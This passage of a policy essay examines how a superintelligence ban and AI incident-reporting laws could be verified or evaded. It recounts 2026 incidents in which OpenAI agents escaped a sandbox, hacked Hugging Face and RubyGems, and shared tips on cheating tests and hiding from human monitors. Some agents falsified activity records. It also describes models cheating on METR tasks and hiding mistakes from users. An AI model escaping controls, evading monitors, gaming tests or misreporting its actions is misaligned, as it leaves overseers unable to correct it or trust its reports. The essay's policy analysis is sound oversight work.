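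Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, largely by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of maximum speed would perform 10^25 operations in about a month, so a site near the limit of reliable detection could train the model in the worked example.

Ownership records help but have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It had located the buildings for only 15 percent, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. A government with inspectors and legal powers should do much better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips is the first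 measure to become unworkable. They considered only technical feasibility, not whether governments would agree.

### Splitting a run among rented machines

A developer without its own data centre might rent computing power from several cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warned that customers could divide a large project into pieces below a reporting threshold, and called this "structuring", a term from banking. It proposed that cloud companies share information to identify customers who do this.

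*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) is fairly optimistic that split runs can be detected. A cloud company can easily notice a run spread over its own data centres. Several companies would have to pool their records to notice a run split among them, which raises privacy and competition-law problems. But a customer would find it hard even to identify more than ten companies with enough capacity, let alone use them all unnoticed.

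This assumes that each cloud company can tell what its customers are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the defence fails if customers can disguise training as ordinary use. Physics limits how well they can disguise it, because training includes a step that takes about twice as many operations as producing an answer, and so uses more energy.

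Spreading a run over more chips may not help the evader either. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes chips that occasionally save records of their work, and inspectors who examine some of those records. It proves that using more chips, each for less time, can't reduce the chance that inspectors find a record of the forbidden run. The proof holds only if the chips keep accurate records and inspectors can sample from all of them. The chips also need to be secure, but MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges that current chips probably couldn't withstand tampering by a government.

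*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more cautious about sites that a developer owns and hides. It suggests that inspections, suppliers' records and satellite images could help reveal them, but that well-guarded sites would be hard to detect this way. It also warns that developers are getting better at training one model across many small clusters. Nearly all these judgements come from engineering arguments and public records, since no inspectorate has yet enforced an AI treaty against someone determined to cheat.

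### Joining the parts

A divided programme is useful only once someone joins the parts. Reinforcement learning has to start from the pre-trained model, so one company must hand that model to the other. A set of specialist models needs software to pass work from one model to another. Each transfer leaves files, contracts and messages that an investigator can ask for, and regulators can test the assembled system even if nobody declared it as a single system.

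It is also hard to divide the work so that none of the people involved realise what they are part of. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists some of those who would know about a secret data centre, from researchers to cooling technicians. It predicts that whistleblowers would come forward, because governments would probably adopt such a treaty only if many people already feared the technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks and interviews as highly feasible ways to verify compliance, and estimates that governments could have them working within a year.

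History gives some reason to doubt this. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked there, many on pieces whose purpose they didn't know. Western governments had suspicions but little detailed evidence until one of Biopreparat's directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, well over a decade after the programme began.

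An AI company would find it harder to keep such a secret, at least in a country where employees can resign and talk to reporters. Its researchers also change jobs often and discuss their work with people elsewhere. A technician may believe a building serves hospitals, but the engineers who combine the models must know what the combination can do. If AI systems take over more of that engineering, fewer people will be able to reveal the secret.

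## What would regulators and the public stop learning?

Regulators learn most of what they know about unreleased AI models from the companies that build them. A reporting law has to define which events a company must report. If the company reads that definition narrowly, it escapes the duty to report, and the regulator never receives the facts it would need to dispute the reading. Jane the woodcarver's bank could see both of her withdrawals, but when an AI developer decides that something on its own servers isn't reportable, outsiders may not know there was anything to decide.

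Stigma gives companies more reason to avoid honest labels. A company that reports an "attack" by its own models can expect investigators, lawsuits and hostile headlines, none of which it can expect if it records "unexpected behaviour" in an internal file instead. Three incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how much the label can matter.

### Three incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents found an unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, apparently to get help with the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary for the Institute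 for Law & AI (LawAI), calls this the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available to the public. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

That spring, other OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they made more than 15,000 edits in roughly two months, sharing tips on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. Stan (2026) writes in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that the public learned of this only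 in September, from Reuters and from outside researchers who had found the edits by searching the open web. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

OpenAI explained its silence about the wiki episode in a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It had disclosed the Hugging Face breach publicly the next day, under its procedure for security incidents, because that breach affected other people's security. It considered the wiki episode an instance of "misalignment", meaning that models had not done what people intended. It had historically treated misalignment as a research question and described it in research publications, and it thought this case resembled ones it had already shared. The choice of category therefore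 determined whether the public heard about the incident. OpenAI may have chosen the category in good faith, since a few thousand strange pages on a dormant wiki don't look much like a break-in. It conceded in the same statement that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

The third incident had happened at RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download software packages. On 11 May 2026 agents began flooding it with hundreds of packages. The registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. Researchers traced the flood to OpenAI four months later. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and that the agents had used 49 of the same files as the agents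 on the wiki.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but said they did so "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. In May, a member of the RubyGems security team had called the same events a "major malicious attack". A comment in one agent's code described it as a "malicious crawler" for documents from the London borough of Southwark. Both accounts may be accurate, because OpenAI was describing the agents' purpose and the security team was describing their actions. The researchers also found that agents had tried to steal users' credentials through an unknown flaw. OpenAI could not confirm this, and RubyGems found no evidence that any attempt succeeded.

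| Incident | OpenAI's description | Report to EU regulators | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Misalignment that led to a security incident | Yes, before OpenAI's public announcement | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI then said its agents were responsible |
| DseWiki, from May 2026 | Misalignment similar to published cases | Yes, on a date the European Commission won't give | Outside researchers and Reuters, in September |
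| RubyGems, May 2026 | Benign tasks | No formal report | Outside researchers, in September |

### "Serious incident" in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, published in October 2026, explains why this duty is uncertain. Lawmakers wrote the definition for finished AI systems with a particular use. They later added rules on general-purpose models but did not adapt it. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

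- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face breach could plausibly count only as harm to property, and "property" in this context seems to mean physical objects. The agents broke into servers but didn't damage them, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

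The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches", such as cyberattacks, and so does a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed. Neither document binds a court. LawAI still finds the broader reading convincing, because the duty exists so that regulators learn about dangers they cannot see for themselves. In Buzas's terms, companies are expected under this reading to follow the rule's purpose where its letter falls short. A company that followed only the letter would not clearly be breaking the law.

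Officials said OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach before it told the public (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* states that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had a report, yet eleven days later Euractiv still listed the wiki among the incidents that OpenAI had not reported. Both could be right if OpenAI filed the report only after the press exposed the incident. The Commission would not say when it received the report, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes,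 although the Act requires reports "without undue delay".

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possible reasons for OpenAI's silence. Either the company still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after the other two incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. LawAI suggests a more innocent reason for the missing EU report, that nobody can be sure what the law requires. If the agents stole nothing and collected only public documents, a careful lawyer could honestly conclude that the breach wasn't "serious". Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty rather narrowly, but one unreported case and one disputed case are weak evidence of a policy. Legal doubt also doesn't explain why, as the researchers understand it, OpenAI never told RubyGems that it was responsible, since it could have done that without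 deciding whether the incident was "serious".

### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act generally applies to models that a company has put on the EU market and, under the Commission's guidelines, to a limited set of internal uses. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement most naturally brought the incident under the Act, and that OpenAI then had to describe the internal model's part too. The internal model could not have triggered the reporting duty on its own, so without Sol's involvement, OpenAI might not have had to report the most serious known incident of its kind to European regulators.

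Developers tend to use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, sometimes with fewer safeguards so that they can test the models' limits. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. A system close to superintelligence would probably spend its first months in internal use, which the reporting rules cover least.

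### "Critical safety incident" in California

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of its four categories require actual harm. Developers must report stolen model weights or a loss of control over a model only if the incident causes injury or death. The third category, for catastrophic risks, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Californians would presumably hear about an accident that large even if no one had to report it. Most of what people fear falls below the harm threshold, as it did under Bybee's organ-failure test.

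The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face agents arguably met the first part of this definition. Some of them falsified records of their own activity, according to LawAI, and OpenAI was testing their hacking, not their honesty. The risk condition is much harder to meet, because the breach hurt nobody and cost relatively little. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

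A developer has to decide how dangerous an event was before it knows whether to report it, but an investigation prompted by the report might be the only way to find out. If two companies had identical breaches, the one that investigated its breach less closely would have a better excuse for not reporting it.

The law's rules on internal use reward ignorance even more directly. Large developers must send the state "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. The law sets no minimum for these assessments. Suppose one company runs twenty tests and gets two alarming results, while another runs three easy ones and gets none. The first company's summary will look worse, though both have complied equally. LawAI concludes that a developer can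 limit what the state learns "by assessing internal-use risk less thoroughly". Outsiders could not tell whether it had done so to keep information from the state or merely to save money.

The public learns little even when developers comply fully. According to LawAI, a developer need only date the event, describe it briefly, explain why it had to be reported and say whether the model was in internal use. Public-records laws don't apply to the report, and the state publishes only an anonymized yearly summary.

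### How capable is a model?

Incident reports describe what went wrong, but a ban on superintelligence would also require figures on what models can do. These figures depend on definitions that evaluators choose, often for good reasons.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust. The model had often cheated, and its horizon was 11.3 hours under the strictest scoring of those attempts, 71 hours under a more lenient one and over 270 hours under the most lenient. If a law restricted models with a horizon above 24 hours, Sol would have been legal only under the strictest scoring.

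The strict figure is probably the best guide to how much work the model can do without cheating. But under strict scoring, a model that gets full marks by tampering with the test is scored as a failure, and a regulator would want to know that it can do this. METR published all three figures, so readers could judge for themselves. A developer facing a legal limit would have a reason to publish only the lowest, and could defend that choice as rigorous.

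Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work, so what counts as leading is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The company also has a second test, whether AI has produced a sustained twofold speed-up. If Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be higher, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, since people have to check what it does. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report both that AI leads a large part of its research and that the speed-up has not reached the twofold threshold. The second test also leaves open what counts as progress and how long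 a speed-up must last to be "sustained".

The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Whether the system counts as an intern depends on how much help an intern is expected to need. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result itself, but it published enough for outsiders to dispute the result.

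### A safeguard that depended on a phrase

Companies also write definitions into their own safety rules. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. As a precaution, it treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards OpenAI must apply as its models become more dangerous. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required protections against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so on this reading OpenAI had also broken the law.

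OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the extra protections to apply only to models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal unaided over a long period. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, and said it had complied with the law. The critics thought the wording was clear, and doubted that OpenAI could rule out such autonomy in a model so good at long tasks.

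OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a skilled hacking program that can't act alone for long is less likely to go rogue. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it when it became inconvenient, and ran the tests its interpretation relied on. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often favor the party that didn't write it. Applying the same principle to safety frameworks would give companies a reason to write them clearly before a release.

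### Would a taboo make this worse?

Companies currently volunteer a good deal of information. OpenAI advertised its research intern, and Anthropic publicised the share of research that Claude leads, partly because such announcements impress investors and recruits. Under a strong taboo on superintelligence, the same announcements would sound like admissions of wrongdoing. A company might stop publishing the figures, then stop collecting them so that no court could demand them. If it did publish something, it would probably choose the lowest number it could defend and a name unlikely to attract attention.

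The history of torture offers some support for this. In November 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, some of which showed waterboarding. But the agency kept written records, which Senate staff later used to count the waterboarding sessions. A large organisation that does something condemned still has to keep track of what it is doing. An AI developer likewise needs to test its models to improve them, so a taboo would be more likely to change what the results are called and who sees them than to end testing. Developers could more easily drop tests that serve only to detect danger.

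A taboo can also lead people to disclose information. OpenAI employees spoke to Reuters about the wiki, presumably because they thought the silence was wrong, and more people would speak if the underlying work were widely condemned. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees who speak out. According to LAist, the protection covers those "whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents". That definition may exclude a technician who learns something by accident.

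Outsiders uncovered the wiki and RubyGems incidents without inside access. Rivals might expose each other too, although a company with similar problems has reason to keep quiet. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported comparable incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

OpenAI kept the wiki episode to itself while the American president was promoting superintelligence and no taboo existed. A planned stock market listing and embarrassment over Hugging Face may have been reason enough for its silence. Public criticism then made the company more open. On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment, along with reports on six cases, including models hiding mistakes from users. Companies disclosed more in that month of criticism than in the previous four months, though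 most of the disclosures came from OpenAI, which others had already caught.

A taboo would probably affect some kinds of information more than others. Whistleblowers and outside researchers are good at revealing events, especially ones that leave traces on other people's computers. They can't supply a monthly figure for how much of a company's research AI systems lead, because that figure exists only if the company calculates it. The public might hear about an escaped model as quickly as it does now, or sooner, but lose the routine measurements that show how close developers are to superintelligence.

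### Reporting what people can observe

California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend a better definition of the incidents that developers must report. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report a list of observable events, whether or not they cause harm: unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and damage to critical infrastructure.

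This would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, and probably the wiki too. It would make RubyGems harder to leave out, although OpenAI might still argue that agents collecting public documents had not carried out an "attack". The list may also be too broad. Arnold and Llerena report METR's finding that models "routinely" try to cheat on its hardest tasks, and every such attempt might count as getting around a control. A small state office could receive thousands of trivial reports and miss an important one. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports, in which companies could combine incidents, with urgent notices only for the most severe ones.

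A developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, so LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This requirement matters if Willison's first explanation is correct and OpenAI couldn't find RubyGems in its logs.

Another proposal, LawAI's amendment, would attach the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model. SB 53 covers incidents only if they involve a model above the state's compute threshold, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face breach exceeded that threshold. Under the amendment, a large developer would report incidents involving any of its general models, including unreleased ones and those still in training. This is the simplest of the remedies and does the most to cover internal models, though a small company with a very efficient model might still not have to report.

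### Near misses and safe harbours

LawAI also wants developers to report near misses and anything else they believe matters to public safety. Tying this to the developer's own opinion is fair, because no one can then punish a company for failing to guess what a regulator would think. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise staff against writing such opinions down.

Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by rewarding candour. In aviation, a pilot who promptly reports a mistake can often avoid a penalty, and LawAI suggests a similar "safe harbor" for AI developers in Europe, where a report already doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. A taboo would make this harder. The American scheme for pilots doesn't protect anyone who reports a crime or an accident, and people who regard building superintelligence as unthinkable would be unlikely to want to forgive a company for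 admitting that it had come close. Lawmakers could protect reports of accidents and lapses while punishing deliberate work on a banned system, but a developer might not know in advance how a prosecutor would classify its conduct.

OpenAI's procedure shows the limits of relying on goodwill. Any employee can flag a case, but the company decides whether to publish it. It aims to disclose straightforward cases within 6 business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12, but it has set no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The complex cases include those that may require telling an injured third party. A company can send a brief notice while it investigates and give the details later, as Arnold and Llerena propose for the law.

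### Who checks the account?

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. OpenAI set the terms of their review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days in its offices. Nolan reports that the review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that such groups depend on the companies for future access and have to weigh how hard they can press. The reviewers did provide independent facts about how the agents had coordinated, which is more than the public has for the other two incidents.

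LawAI proposes giving California the power to compel records and testimony, and to examine the systems with help from experts the state retains. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. They would also report every quarter on the risks from their internal models and from automated AI research, instead of summarizing whatever assessments they chose to make, as they do now. A regulator with these powers could specify how to score a test in which the model cheats, or demand the results under each scoring method. It could also read the logs from before and after an incident without relying on the company's view of which week mattered.
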